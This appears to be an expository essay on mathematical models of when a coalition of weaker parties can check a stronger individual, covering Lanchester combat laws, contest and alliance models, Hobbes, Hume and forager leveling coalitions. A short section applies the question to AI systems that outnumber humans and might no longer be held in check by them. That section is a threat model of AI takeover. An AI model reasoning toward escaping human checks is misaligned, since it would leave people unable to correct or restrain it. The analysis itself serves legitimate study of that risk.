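# When can a coalition check a stronger individual? Formal models, evidence, and the case of humans and AI

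## The question and the three conditions a coalition must meet

A coalition is two or more parties who act together against a target. Researchers in the mathematics of combat, the economics of contests, the theory of coalition games and evolutionary biology have built mathematical models of when a coalition of weaker parties can check a stronger one. The same simple case applies to all of these models. An individual of strength R faces N others, each of strength 1. R is therefore the strength ratio, meaning the stronger individual's strength divided by that of one typical weaker party. The question is how large R can grow before the others can no longer hold that individual in check.

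A coalition must meet three conditions to keep a stronger individual in check. Its members must be able to win together if there is a fight. Each member must do better by joining than by staying out. And they must stay together after they win, because otherwise the same individual, or another strong one, could dominate them. A coalition can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

### Six hunters and fifteen units of meat

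Suppose six hunters share 15 units of meat. The strongest has a strength of 3 and takes 10 units, which leaves 1 unit for each of the other five. If the five drive him off, they divide everything and get 3 units each. Suppose also that strengths simply add up and that the stronger side always wins. Five beats three, so the coalition would win. It would also beat anyone else weaker than 5, which makes 5 the winning threshold, the strength ratio above which the coalition would lose. (Adding strengths up is itself a guess. In the two combat models of the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, a side's strength grows with its numbers in one and with the square of its numbers in the other.)

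Now suppose each fighter loses R/2 units to wounds and risk, so that fighting a stronger opponent does more harm. A party's payoff is its gains minus its losses. Against an opponent of strength 3, each winning fighter's payoff is a gain of 3 units minus a loss of 1.5, or 1.5 units, which is more than the 1 unit he had before. Against an opponent of strength 4.5, the five would still win, but each would get only 0.75 units, which is less than he had before. The joining threshold, the strength ratio above which a weaker party does better by staying out, is 4 in this example. Someone with a strength between 4 and 5 can therefore keep taking two thirds of the meat even though the five could defeat him.

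Even at a strength of 3, four fighters are enough to win, so the fifth can stay at home. If he still gets a share, he has 3 units and no wounds, and each of the five would prefer to be him. An equilibrium is a set of choices at which nobody can do better by changing only his own, and this example has two kinds. In one, four hunters fight and the fifth stays at home. If any fighter dropped out, the coalition would lose and he would fall back to 1 unit. In the other, nobody fights, because a man who attacked alone would lose 1.5 units and gain nothing. So five people with the same strengths and the same amount of meat may either overthrow the strongest hunter or live under him indefinitely.

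Real fights are also uncertain. A contest success function is a formula that turns the strengths of rivals into their chances of winning. A common form gives the coalition this chance:

N^d / (N^d + R^d)

The exponent d, the decisiveness of the contest, sets how strongly an advantage in strength raises the chance of winning. For five hunters against a strength of 3, the chance is about 63% when d is 1, 74% when d is 2 and 82% when d is 3. If defeat merely returns the five to 1 unit each, less their wounds, a joint attack is better than leaving things alone only when the chance of winning is above 75%. So when d is 1 or 2, the five are likely to win but still do better to put up with him.

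Suppose the five hunters have fought and won. Any three of them are stronger than the other two, and by expelling those two they could raise their own shares from 3 units to 5. The two outcasts would get nothing, which is less than they had before the fight. It is harder to say whether the three would risk this, since two of them might then turn on the third. The stability condition is what must hold for the coalition not to turn on its own members after it wins. It also affects the decision to join, because a hunter who expects to be expelled has no reason to fight.

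Biologists usually count payoffs as fitness, meaning success in leaving offspring. Van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel (2004), in *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males*, do this for primates, measuring each male's payoff by his share of the group's fertilizations. They require a coalition to be feasible, which means strong enough to beat its target, and profitable, which means that each member gains more fitness than he loses through the effort. These conditions are hard to meet together because the model also uses a male's share as the measure of his strength. When the top male gets nearly all the fertilizations, taking his place would bring a large gain, but he is stronger than the rest combined. A few subordinates can easily beat him when shares are nearly equal, but they then gain little from his rank. Van Schaik and colleagues also warn that if the winners climb over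 several ranks at once, the males they passed are worse off, and the loser can join with those males to get his place back.

Submission can be an equilibrium too. *Dominance in humans* (Zeng et al.) describes evolutionary models of animals that live in groups. Under many conditions, the stable strategy is for some animals to yield resources to particular others, which produces a rank order. The absence of a revolt is therefore poor evidence that the subordinates would lose one.

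### Hobbes and Hume on equality of power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes used the idea that numbers can cancel out strength to argue that people are by nature nearly equal. He granted that one man may be stronger or quicker than another, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" who are in the same danger. People are equal in the sense that nobody is far enough ahead to be safe from the rest. Only confederacy requires a coalition, since one person can kill in secret if the target is sometimes vulnerable, as when he sleeps, eats or turns his back.

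Four chapters later, Hobbes considers what people need for their common defence and gives all three conditions in rough form. He says that no fixed number of people is enough, because the number needed depends on the enemy. The group is large enough when the enemy's odds are not so visibly good that they tempt him to attack. (This is a test of deterrence, and a group can pass it without being sure to win.) Hobbes addresses joining when he says that promises bind nobody without force behind them: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Even a great multitude is useless if its members all follow their own judgement, since they get in each other's way and a few people who agree can subdue them. A victorious alliance does not last either, because once the common enemy has gone, differences of interest drive the allies back into war with one another.

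Hobbes's remedy is for everyone to hand over their power to one man or assembly, who can then force them all to keep the peace. This is an awkward solution for a group worried about domination, because it holds the coalition together by creating a party far stronger than any of its members.

A century later Hume, in *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, asked what would follow if the equality were missing. He argued that justice exists only because it is useful, and he tested the claim on imaginary worlds where it would have no use, such as one of unlimited abundance or one of universal kindness. Another case was a species of rational creatures living among humans, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought our humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not bind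 us toward them, and they could own nothing except by our permission. Rules of property restrain the strong because breaking them brings trouble, so they would serve no purpose where the weak could never cause any.

In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac connects this passage with "the rough equality of power" and calls it controversial. According to *Hume on Resentment*, the creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but they neither take part in nor benefit from the conventions that give rise to duties of justice.

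Hume's condition is easier to meet than Hobbes's. The weak only need to be able to make domination a net loss for the strong, even if they could not kill the strong or win a fight. If the strongest hunter had a strength of 6, the other five would lose to him. He takes 10 units, which is 7.5 more than an equal share of 2.5. If he expected a revolt and would lose more than 7.5 units putting it down, he would do better to share equally.

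Two of Hume's illustrations complicate his argument. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians tempted them to see themselves as masters over creatures too weak to resist, and that they threw off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity" in their treatment of them. This gives reason to doubt that gentle treatment would survive when justice lapsed, as he expected. He also observed that men, when united, have enough bodily force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy". Here the stronger side forms the coalition, and it fails because its members have ties to the people they are supposed to hold down.

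### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

Hobbes and Hume argued largely from imagined cases, but the anthropologist Christopher Boehm looked for real ones. In his 1993 article *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, he tried to explain why people in many small societies live more or less as political equals, even though the African great apes and human chiefdoms and states have marked hierarchies. Earlier anthropologists had mostly attributed this equality to circumstances, such as nomads' inability to accumulate much wealth. Boehm proposed that the followers create it on purpose. He used the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" for a group whose rank and file jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. The rank and file form a leveling coalition, one in which every member ranks below the target.

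Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, describes how nomadic foragers keep a would-be chief in check. They begin with gossip, criticism and ridicule, or simply ignore his orders. If that fails, they may shun him, expel him, or move away without him, and they kill him only as a last resort. The early steps take little effort and carry little risk for each person, which largely solves the problem of joining, and foragers tend to take them before the upstart has become frightening.

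Once he has become frightening, the full problem returns. As Boehm puts it, "whoever speaks up first may be putting his life in danger". In one case from Greenland, a physically powerful shaman killed repeatedly, and the others in his band merely treated him with great respect. This looks much like the equilibrium in which nobody fights. Weapons and stealth can reduce the risk of acting. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, any man with hunting weapons can kill someone he fears by ambush or in his sleep, at little risk to himself. An impulsive killing in broad daylight among the !Kung of the Kalahari went badly, and other people were hurt as well. Afterwards, an angry relative may take revenge and set off a chain of killings. Bands often deal with this by having one of the target's own kinsmen carry out the execution.

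The evidence for this is thin, as Boehm acknowledged. He went through scores of ethnographies to find a few dozen usable reports, and did not sample them statistically because the material did not allow it. He found reports of execution on three continents, and thought many came from stories the bands told about killings no ethnographer had witnessed. He knew of no nomadic band in which a bully had ruled for life or passed on his power. But anthropologists typically stay for a year or two, so they could easily have missed one.

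Even a fuller record would not show how much of the equality is due to coalitions. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, show that supposedly egalitarian societies are often unequal in seven domains, among them leadership, gender and reproduction. They count status leveling as only one of several processes that keep people relatively equal, along with sharing food on demand and being free to move elsewhere. Boehm's cases do establish that small groups sometimes remove a dangerous man, but the strength ratio in those cases was modest. By his account, an average band has about half a dozen adult hunters, so a bully faced perhaps five men with the same weapons as his.

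### Why the question comes up for AI

Hobbes's equality rests on facts about human bodies: everyone sleeps, anyone can die of a wound, and hardly anyone can defeat five others. If good conduct among humans rests partly on that rough equality of power, it matters whether the equality would survive AI systems far more capable than any person. Such a system might have no single body to attack, and it might run as many copies at once, in which case the weaker side would no longer be the only one with numbers. On Hume's argument, if human resistance could no longer affect such a system, people would keep their property by its permission and depend on whatever humanity it had. How worrying this is depends a good deal on how much of good conduct rests on equality of power. People also keep promises out of affection, habit and principle, and an AI system might treat humans well for reasons unrelated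 to what a coalition could do to it. The formal models of conflict between humans and AI mainly cover the case where it has no such reasons.

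## How numbers trade against individual strength in combat models

The five hunters beat a man of strength 3 because their strengths added up. Whether strengths actually add up depends on how many of the five can attack him at once. Lanchester's two models, from the start of the First World War, cover contrasting cases. *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916) called one result the "N-square law", and later writers named the other the linear law.

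Both models describe a battle by the rate at which each side loses members. In both, everyone on a side is alike, no reinforcements arrive, and the fight continues until one side is gone. The stronger side starts with M fighters and the weaker side with N, and m and n are the numbers still alive at any moment. A fighter's ability is the rate at which it kills opponents, which is R on the stronger side and 1 on the weaker side. When M is 1, one strong individual faces N others.

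### Duels along a line

Suppose the two sides meet in a narrow place where each fighter can engage only one opponent. If l pairs are fighting at a given moment, the numbers change at these rates:

dm/dt = −l

dn/dt = −R × l

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dn/dm = R, so the weaker side loses R members for every one it kills. The number of pairs has cancelled out, which means that the length of the line affects how long the battle lasts but not who wins. Adding up the losses from the start gives:

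N − n = R × (M − m)

The stronger side wins if some of its members are still alive when n reaches zero, which requires RM > N. A single individual (M = 1) therefore wins only if R > N. This is the linear law, which the hunters followed.

The same law holds if each side fires into an area without aiming at anyone. A side's hits then depend on how many people are shooting and how many are standing in the area. Both loss rates are therefore proportional to m times n, their ratio is again R, and the rest of the derivation does not change.

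### Many attacking one

Now suppose that everyone can reach everyone and picks a target. Each side then loses members at a rate that depends only on how many opponents it faces and how good they are:

dm/dt = −n

dn/dt = −R × m

Dividing gives dn/dm = Rm/n, or n dn = Rm dm. Adding up the losses now produces squares:

N² − n² = R × (M² − m²)

The stronger side wins if RM² is greater than N², so a single individual needs R to be greater than N². Against ten opponents, he must be more than 100 times as strong as each of them, compared with more than 10 times under the linear law. He has to defeat ten people instead of one, and because all ten attack him at once, he has about a tenth of the time to do it.

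*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of lecture notes, explains the square law by comparing 1,000 rifles with 200 machine guns, each with 25 times a rifle's firepower. The machine guns have five times the rifles' total firepower. But five rifles can aim at each machine gun, so it lasts a fifth as long as a rifle and does five times a rifle's damage before it is knocked out, which makes the two sides equal.

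Under the square law, a small advantage in numbers can outweigh a larger one in skill. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) compares a side whose members are 30% better fighters with a side that has 20% more members. The better fighters win under the linear law, since 1.3 is more than 1.2, but the larger side wins under the square law, which squares its numerical advantage to 1.44.

The winning side's losses also differ between the two laws. Johnson and MacKay consider a soldier whose side outnumbers equally skilled opponents by 3 to 1 and fights until they are all dead. Under the linear law, each opponent kills one attacker before dying, so the soldier has a 1 in 3 chance of being killed. Under the square law, his chance is about 1 in 18, because the opponents die too quickly to kill many attackers.

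The choice of law affects the joining threshold as well as the winning threshold. The five hunters defeat a man of strength 3 under either law. But in a fight to the death, three of the five die under the linear law, a risk of 60% each, while the risk under the square law is about 6%. A coalition that is sure to win may therefore be impossible to recruit if its members must fight one at a time, but easy to recruit if they can attack together. Johnson and MacKay argue that most lethal fighting in human evolution consisted of raids in which many attacked a few, and that people may have evolved to judge a group's strength by something like the square of its size. The mathematical biologist Sergey Gavrilets built the square law into an evolutionary model of leveling coalitions.

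### The numbers exponent

The linear and square laws are two points on a scale of possible exponents. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) describes a model by Bracken in which the damage a group deals grows as its numbers to the power p, and the damage it takes grows as its numbers to the power q. The group's strength then grows as its numbers to the power 1 + p − q. With aimed attacks, p is 1 because ten attackers deal ten times the damage of one, and q is 0 because adding attackers does not make their opponent kill any faster, so the exponent is 2. With blind shooting, p is still 1, but q is also 1 because a crowd is easier to hit, so the exponent falls to 1.

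Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, analyse a wider family of equations in which the two sides can have different exponents. They show that the four powers in these equations affect the outcome only through two combinations, one for each side. Fights with different powers can therefore have the same winner and the same number of survivors, even if one lasts much longer. They also point out that intermediate exponents are nearly as old as the theory, since M. Osipov, who published a similar model in Russia in 1915, considered an exponent of 3/2. That exponent would put the threshold against ten opponents at about 32.

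All of these versions leave out something that matters in a hand-to-hand fight. Lanchester was thinking of guns, and a better gun does not stop bullets. A bigger and more skilful animal both hurts its opponents more and gets hurt less. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, therefore added two exponents, θ for numbers and λ for individual ability. In the notation used here, their equations are:

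dm/dt = −n × m^(2−θ) / R^(λ−1)

dn/dt = −R × m × n^(2−θ)

When θ is 2 and λ is 1, these are the equations of the square law. Lowering θ makes a group's losses rise with its own numbers, as they would if more bodies meant more encounters. Raising λ above 1 makes the strong fighter die more slowly. When λ is 2, his own ability protects him as much as his opponents' ability endangers him. Dividing and adding up as before gives:

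N^θ − n^θ = R^λ × (M^θ − m^θ)

For one individual facing N opponents, the winning threshold is R = N^(θ/λ). The ratio θ/λ is the numbers exponent, e. Against ten opponents, the threshold is 100 under the square law and 10 under the linear law, but only about 3.2 when θ is 1 and λ is 2.

Part of that drop comes from how "strength" is defined. In the last case, a fighter with a strength of 3.2 kills 3.2 times as fast as his opponents and takes 3.2 times as long to kill. Multiplying the two gives 10, the linear law's figure again. Under the square law, a fighter who kills ten times as fast and takes ten times as long to kill is an even match for ten opponents. A strength ratio from one model can be compared with a threshold from another only if it is clear whether the ratio measures killing speed alone or durability too.

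Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons expected numbers to matter less among social animals than among Lanchester's riflemen, and possibly less than individual ability. They proposed testing this by pitting ants from two colonies against each other in different proportions and finding the value of θ that makes the pattern of deaths consistent. Researchers have since staged such fights with ants and termites.

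### Diminishing returns to extra attackers

The square law also implies, implausibly, that a hundred attackers hurt one victim ten times as fast as ten do, although a hundred people cannot all reach one body. The modeller Joshua Epstein criticized Lanchester's equations for ignoring this kind of crowding.

Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons dealt with it by making each side's death rate level off as it becomes more heavily outnumbered. If a group faces r opponents for each of its own members, its members die at a rate proportional to:

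g(r) = K × r / (A + r)

K is the upper limit that the rate approaches as the number of attackers per victim grows. A, the half-saturation point, is the number of attackers per victim at which the rate reaches half of K. If A = 3, three attackers per victim do half the maximum harm, and ten do 77% of it.

The threshold lies where both sides shrink in the same proportion. The lone individual faces N opponents, so his death rate is proportional to g(N). Each of his opponents faces only 1/N of an enemy, so theirs is proportional to R × g(1/N). When λ is 1, setting the two equal gives:

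R = g(N) / g(1/N) = N × (AN + 1) / (N + A)

The ceiling K cancels out. *Fights Among Ants and Other Social Animals*, from the same lecture series, gives the general form of this condition for groups of any size. With ten opponents and A = 3, the threshold is 310/13, or about 24. If strength also protects, so that λ = 2, the threshold is the square root of 310/13, or about 4.9.

The formula becomes the square law when A is so large that crowding never sets in, and it reduces exactly to the linear law when A is 1. For values in between, the exponent on numbers changes with the size of the group. With A = 3, the threshold for ten opponents is 10 to the power 1.38. For very large groups it approaches 3N, so doubling the coalition only doubles the strength it can match. Extra members then help mostly by replacing those who fall. An exponent measured in three-against-one fights may therefore overstate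 what a group of a hundred could do.

### One individual and the role of chance

Lanchester's equations treat each side's numbers as shrinking smoothly. This is reasonable for large, unequal armies, where the luck of individual shots averages out, but not for small or close fights. In *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, Kearney and Martin (2019) study a version in which chance decides who falls next. Under square-law conditions, 12 fighters beat 10 equally good ones about 77% of the time, while the original equations make their win certain. For 120 against 100, the paper's approximation for large battles puts the chance at about 99%, so most of the uncertainty in the smaller fight comes from its small numbers.

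The smooth equations are inaccurate for a side as small as one individual, and they also imply something impossible. When m falls from 1 to 0.5, half of him is dead and the other half is still fighting, at half strength. Wounds may weaken a real fighter, but assuming that he fights at full strength until he falls is simpler and probably closer to the truth.

In that version he removes opponents one at a time at rate R, and each surviving opponent strikes at rate 1, where a single successful strike is fatal. While k opponents are alive, they kill him at a total rate of k. The chance that he removes the next opponent before anyone kills him is therefore R/(R + k). To win he has to do this with N opponents left, then with N − 1, and so on down to the last, so his chance of winning is the product of all these terms:

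R/(R + 1) × R/(R + 2) × … × R/(R + N)

*New Results on a Stochastic Duel Game* (Lin, 2013) gives a formula for groups of any size, which Brown derived in 1963. When one side has a single member, the formula reduces to this product. Against ten opponents, the individual has even odds when R is about 76. He wins only 1.5% of the time when R is 10, the linear-law threshold, and about 59% of the time when R is 100, the square-law threshold.

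He has even odds at an R below 100 because he no longer weakens as the fight goes on. He faces ten attackers for an average time of 1/R, then nine for the same average time, and so on, for a total of 55/R expected fatal strikes. If he always died exactly when the expected number of fatal strikes reached 1, an R of 55 would be enough. But his time of death is also random, and someone who faces one expected fatal strike survives only 37% of the time, so he needs an R above 55 for an even chance.

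| Model | Winning threshold | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear law | N | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| Square law | N² | 25 | 100 | 10,000 |
| θ = 1, λ = 2 | √N | 2.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Diminishing returns, A = 3, λ = 1 | N(3N + 1)/(N + 3) | 10 | 24 | 292 |
| One individual with chance (even odds) | about 0.72N² when N is large | 20 | 76 | 7,250 |

Adding chance to the model lowers the threshold by about a quarter but leaves the exponent at 2. It also makes the outcome uncertain over a wide range of strengths. Against ten opponents, the individual's probability of winning rises from 10% at a strength of about 21 to 90% at about 520. Neither side can be confident of winning within that range, so the strong individual has as much reason as the coalition to avoid a fight.

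Chance also makes a fight more dangerous for the winners. When the five hunters fight a man of strength 3, each hunter's risk of death is about 6% under the smooth square law. It rises to 14% in the chance version, although the man wins less than 4% of those fights.

The product also assumes that all the opponents are alike. When they differ, the individual has to choose an order in which to attack them, and ten opponents allow more than 3.6 million orders. Lin explains that no general rule ranks the targets, because which of two opponents the individual should attack first can depend on who else is still alive. The coalition's members therefore do not share the danger equally, and a member who expects to be attacked first has the most reason to stay out of the fight.

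### How each side tries to choose the conditions

The numbers exponent depends on the conditions of the fight, which both sides can often influence. A coalition wants open ground where everyone can attack at once. MacKay advises a side with few but better fighters to prevent a general mêlée and pick opponents off.

The strong individual can do this by meeting the coalition in parts. Johnson and MacKay give the example of 100 fighters who face two groups of 50 equally good ones. If the two groups fight together, both sides are annihilated. If the 100 fight one group and then the other, they win with 71 survivors under the square law. By the same reasoning, a lone fighter needs a strength of 100 to beat ten opponents together, 50 if they come in two groups of five, and 10 if they come one at a time. In the chance version, the strength he needs for even odds falls from 76 to about 41 and then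 to about 14. Coordination is therefore worth as much to a coalition as a large increase in numbers, since ten people who arrive one by one are roughly as dangerous as four who arrive together.

He can also stand where only a few can reach him. *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) models a side that can bring only a fraction μ of its force into action at first and holds the rest back as replacements. Applied to one individual who can always strike, its result gives a threshold of N² × μ(2 − μ). If half of ten opponents can reach him, the threshold falls only from 100 to 75. If one can reach him at a time, it falls to 19, which is still above the linear law's 10 because in these equations his striking power fades as he is worn down. Blocking half the attackers helps him little because replacements fill the places of those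 who fall for much of the fight, so he needs a very narrow gap.

Atkinson and colleagues mention the 1982 Battle of Ein-A-Tinna, in which six Syrian tanks held off 30 Israeli ones. The Syrians took up a position where the terrain forced the Israelis into a single column, so in effect all six Syrian tanks fought one Israeli tank at a time.

The coalition can improve its odds by fighting from cover, so that the strong individual cannot tell which targets are already dead and wastes part of his effort. In the model of Atkinson and colleagues, this doubles the killing rate he needs against ten opponents, from 100 to 200. Adding one decoy for each real opponent raises it to 400.

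A coalition's willingness to take losses matters at least as much as the ground. Lanchester assumed a fight to the death, but most groups break off long before then, and Atkinson and colleagues include a point at which a side withdraws. If a coalition gives up once its numbers fall to a fraction β of what they were, the threshold under the square law, with everyone able to attack, becomes N² × (1 − β²). Ten people who will fight until five are left can match a strength of 75. If they run as soon as one of them dies, they can match only 19. In the chance version they can match only 10, since the individual just has to kill one person before any of the ten kills him. A strong individual may therefore not need to beat the whole coalition if killing one member scares off the rest.

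Johnson and MacKay use two fights between Sioux warriors under Crazy Horse and the US Army to show why terrain matters. In 1866, two thousand warriors surrounded 81 cavalrymen and killed them all. The next year, a thousand of them attacked 26 soldiers and a few civilians inside a corral of wagons. When they charged on foot up a narrow ravine, those in front blocked the aim of those behind, while several soldiers could fire at each man who reached the front. The attackers withdrew after several hours. The soldiers in the second fight also had new breech-loading rifles and several thousand rounds of ammunition, which would have raised their strength ratio on any terrain. Battle records rarely fit the square law, and Johnson and MacKay think one reason is that the outnumbered side can usually do something to avoid the conditions the law requires.

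The advantage of favourable ground may not last. At Thermopylae in 480 BC, a few hundred Spartans held a mountain pass for three days against tens of thousands of Persians, who could attack only one rank at a time. Then a Greek traitor led a Persian force along a hidden path behind the Spartans, who had to fight on more than one front.

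## When joining pays: contest models of alliances

The combat models give a coalition's chance of winning, but a weaker party deciding whether to join also needs to know what its share of a victory would be worth and what would happen to it if it stayed out. Economists study this decision with contest models, in which several rivals compete for a prize. These models apply to war, lobbying, lawsuits and election campaigns.

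### Ratios and differences of strength

The hunters' chances in the opening example came from the ratio form of the contest success function, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced. For any number of rivals, each rival's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power d, divided by the sum of all the rivals' strengths, each raised to the power d. The exponent d measures how decisive the contest is. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that Lanchester's equations are the extreme case in which d is infinite and the stronger side always wins. Adding chance to Lanchester's model makes it much less decisive. Near even odds, a fight between one individual and ten behaves like a ratio contest with a d of about 1.3.

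Hirshleifer proposed an alternative, the difference form, in which a party's chance against one opponent is:

1 / (1 + exp(k × (y − x)))

Here x is the party's own strength, y is the opponent's, and k plays the same role as d. Ewerhart and Sun's *The n-player Hirshleifer contest* distinguishes the two forms by whether luck multiplies a party's strength or adds to it. Strengths of 10 and 20 are as unequal as strengths of 1 and 2 in the ratio form, but far more unequal in the difference form, because the gap is 10 instead of 1. A threshold stated as a strength ratio therefore carries over from weak groups to strong ones only if the ratio form holds.

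The two forms also differ on whether anyone ever declines to fight. Suppose the rivals choose how much effort to make, and that effort counts as their strength. Under the ratio form, complete peace cannot last, because the slightest effort wins the whole prize if nobody else makes any. Under the difference form, a small effort gives only a small advantage, and peace between two equals is an equilibrium if the prize is worth no more than 4/k. One side may also submit. In an example of Hirshleifer's, k is 0.04, and one party values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first puts in about 66 units of effort and the second puts in none, yet the second still keeps about 7% of the prize. Ewerhart and Sun find that with more than two rivals and a fair amount of luck, at most one rival makes any effort.

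Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit fights on open ground with full information, and the difference form to suit fights in which the loser can hide or the winner gets tired. Theorists have mostly used the ratio form. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya identify four ways to derive contest success functions from more basic assumptions, and the ratio form follows from all four.

### Two rivals against a third

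Skaperdas (1998), in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, models three rivals with fixed strengths. Two of them can join forces against the third, and if they win, they then fight each other for the prize. He finds that an alliance forms if and only if the contest has increasing returns, meaning that the allies' combined strength counts for more than their separate strengths added together.

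This is easy to derive for the ratio form. Call the two possible allies' strengths a and b, and the third party's strength c. If all three fight separately, the first has this chance of winning:

a^d / (a^d + b^d + c^d)

As an ally, it has to win twice, first alongside its partner and then against its partner:

(a + b)^d / ((a + b)^d + c^d) × a^d / (a^d + b^d)

The second factor is also the first party's share of the pair's combined chances when all three fight separately. The alliance therefore leaves the split between the two unchanged, and both gain if it raises their combined chance of beating the third. The pair's combined weight against the third party's c^d is a^d + b^d if they fight separately and (a + b)^d if they ally. Allying increases this weight only when d is above 1.

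Suppose two parties have strength 1 and a third has strength 3. When d is 1, each weaker party has a 20% chance of winning if everyone fights separately. If the two ally, they win 40% of the time and split the prize evenly, so each still gets 20% of it on average. When d is 2, allying raises each weaker party's average share from 9% to 15%. When d is 0.5, allying lowers it from 27% to 22%.

Pooled strength can also count for more because the allies fight at the same time. In the combat models, N equal fighters match a single opponent of strength N^e, where e is the numbers exponent. With this added to the contest, the condition for a profitable alliance changes from d > 1 to e × d > 1. Under the square law, where e is 2, any d above 0.5 is enough. The fight of one against ten meets this condition easily, since 2 × 1.3 is 2.6. In the difference form, two allies of strength 1 gain only if k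 is above about 0.69.

In the ratio form, the two weakest parties ally because each would rather face the other in the final fight than face the strongest. They can gain unequally from this. Bloch (2010), in *Endogenous formation of alliances in conflicts*, reports an example by Tan and Wang that amounts to strengths of 6, 5 and 2 with a d of 2. If all three fight separately, their chances of winning are 55%, 38% and 6%. If the two weaker parties ally, the chances become 42%, 50% and 8%. The alliance makes the middle party the most likely winner but raises the weakest party's chance by only 2 percentage points.

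### A worked joining threshold

So far joining has cost nothing, so when d is above 1 the alliance pays however strong the third party is. A cost changes this. Let the two weaker parties have a strength of 1 each and the stronger one a strength of s, and let d be 2. Each ally's chance of winning the prize is 2/(4 + s²) in the alliance and 1/(2 + s²) if everyone fights separately. The gain from allying is the difference:

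s² / ((4 + s²) × (2 + s²))

The gain is small when s is small, because a weak third party would rarely win anyway and the allies can take little from it. The gain peaks at 8.6% of the prize when s is about 1.7, then shrinks because the allies rarely beat a strong third party. If joining costs each ally 2% of the prize, it is no longer worthwhile once s exceeds about 6.6, the joining threshold.

At that point the alliance would win only about 8% of the time. The winning threshold, where the two sides have even odds, is just 2. For the hunters, the joining threshold was lower than the winning threshold. Here the allies do better to fight together even when they will almost certainly lose, because the model assumes a fight will happen anyway.

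Costs have a strong effect on the threshold. Halving the cost to 1% raises it to 9.7, and a cost above 8.6% rules the alliance out at any strength. The effect of d is less obvious, as these joining thresholds for two weaker parties show:

| Decisiveness | Cost of 1% | Cost of 2% | Cost of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1 | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| d = 1.5 | 11.0 | 6.2 | never pays |
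| d = 2 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| d = 3 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

Raising d makes pooling more valuable, but it also makes a much stronger opponent harder to beat. At a cost of 2%, the threshold peaks when d is about 1.8, then falls towards 2 as the outcome becomes certain. At the same cost and d = 2, the threshold rises from 6.6 to about 18 if numbers follow the square law.

Increasing the group's size also has opposing effects. With the same d and cost per member, the joining threshold is about 13 for five weaker parties and 18 for ten, and it peaks at about 23 for a group of roughly 23 members. A group of 36 or more never gains by allying, because each member's share of the prize is too small to cover the cost. Bloch describes early work with a similar pattern, in which small groups did better when the prize had to be divided and large groups did better when everyone could enjoy all of it. Freedom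 from a bully is closer to a prize that everyone can enjoy in full.

These figures for larger groups compare an alliance of everyone with no alliance. A single member faces a different choice, because the others may fight without him. If he would get an equal share of the winnings whether or not he joined, joining nine others would gain him at most about 0.5% of the prize, however strong the opponent. He would therefore not join if it meant giving up the equivalent of 2% of the prize.

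### What happens to those who stay out

The threshold of 6.6 depends on the assumption that a party who refuses the alliance has to fight alone, but often the alternative to joining is peace. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, model three members of a ruling group who divide the benefits of office in proportion to their strength unless someone starts a fight. As in Skaperdas's model, allies who win then fight each other.

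For every d above 1, two equally strong parties gain from attacking the third, compared with this peace, only if the third's strength is below 2. With a d of 2 and a cost of 2%, the joining threshold falls to 1.7. But peace may not be available when the third party's strength is above 2. Polborn and Polborn show that a party stronger than the other two combined expects more from fighting both than from its share in peace, as long as fighting destroys none of the prize. If it attacks both, they do better to defend together.

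The strong party could also keep more than a proportional share. If it took everything, the other two could lose only the cost of joining, and they would ally against it if it were up to 9.8 times as strong as either of them. It can make a revolt unprofitable by leaving them enough of the prize. If it is three times as strong as either of them, it is safe when each gets at least 13.4%, which is less than the 20% they would get in proportion to their strength.

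A third alternative is to let someone else fight first. Suppose the strong party attacks one of the weaker ones and the other can watch. The bystander will have to face the winner, but it runs no risk in the first round, and the strong party might lose. If joining costs nothing, the bystander helps the victim only when the strong party's strength is above about 2.2. If joining costs 2% of the prize, it never helps.

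| What happens to a weaker party that does not join | When it joins (d = 2, cost of 2%) |
|---|---|
| All three parties fight separately | Strength ratio below 6.6 |
| Peace, with shares in proportion to strength | Strength ratio below 1.7 |
| Peace, with everything going to the strongest | Strength ratio below 9.8 |
| The other weaker party fights the strongest first | Never |

The joining threshold for a given group therefore depends on the alternative to joining. In these examples, the choice of alternative matters more than doubling the cost or changing d from 2 to 3.

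When the two weaker parties are unequal, the weaker of them is more likely to refuse an alliance. Polborn and Polborn find that the stronger one always gains from the alliance, compared with peace, if the pair's combined strength exceeds the third party's. The weaker one may not, because it would probably lose the later fight against its ally. In the example with strengths of 6, 5 and 2, the weakest party would have a share of about 15% in peace but can expect only 8% as an ally.

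The middle party can sometimes get around a refusal by attacking the strongest on its own. Once the peace is broken, the weakest does better to join the attack than to wait and probably face the strongest alone, provided d is high enough. Polborn and Polborn suggest that the First World War can be read this way, with Serbia and Austria starting a conflict that drew in Russia and Germany. Their model has only three parties, but in leveling coalitions generally, people who would never agree to start a revolt may join one that is already under way.

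### The alliance puzzle

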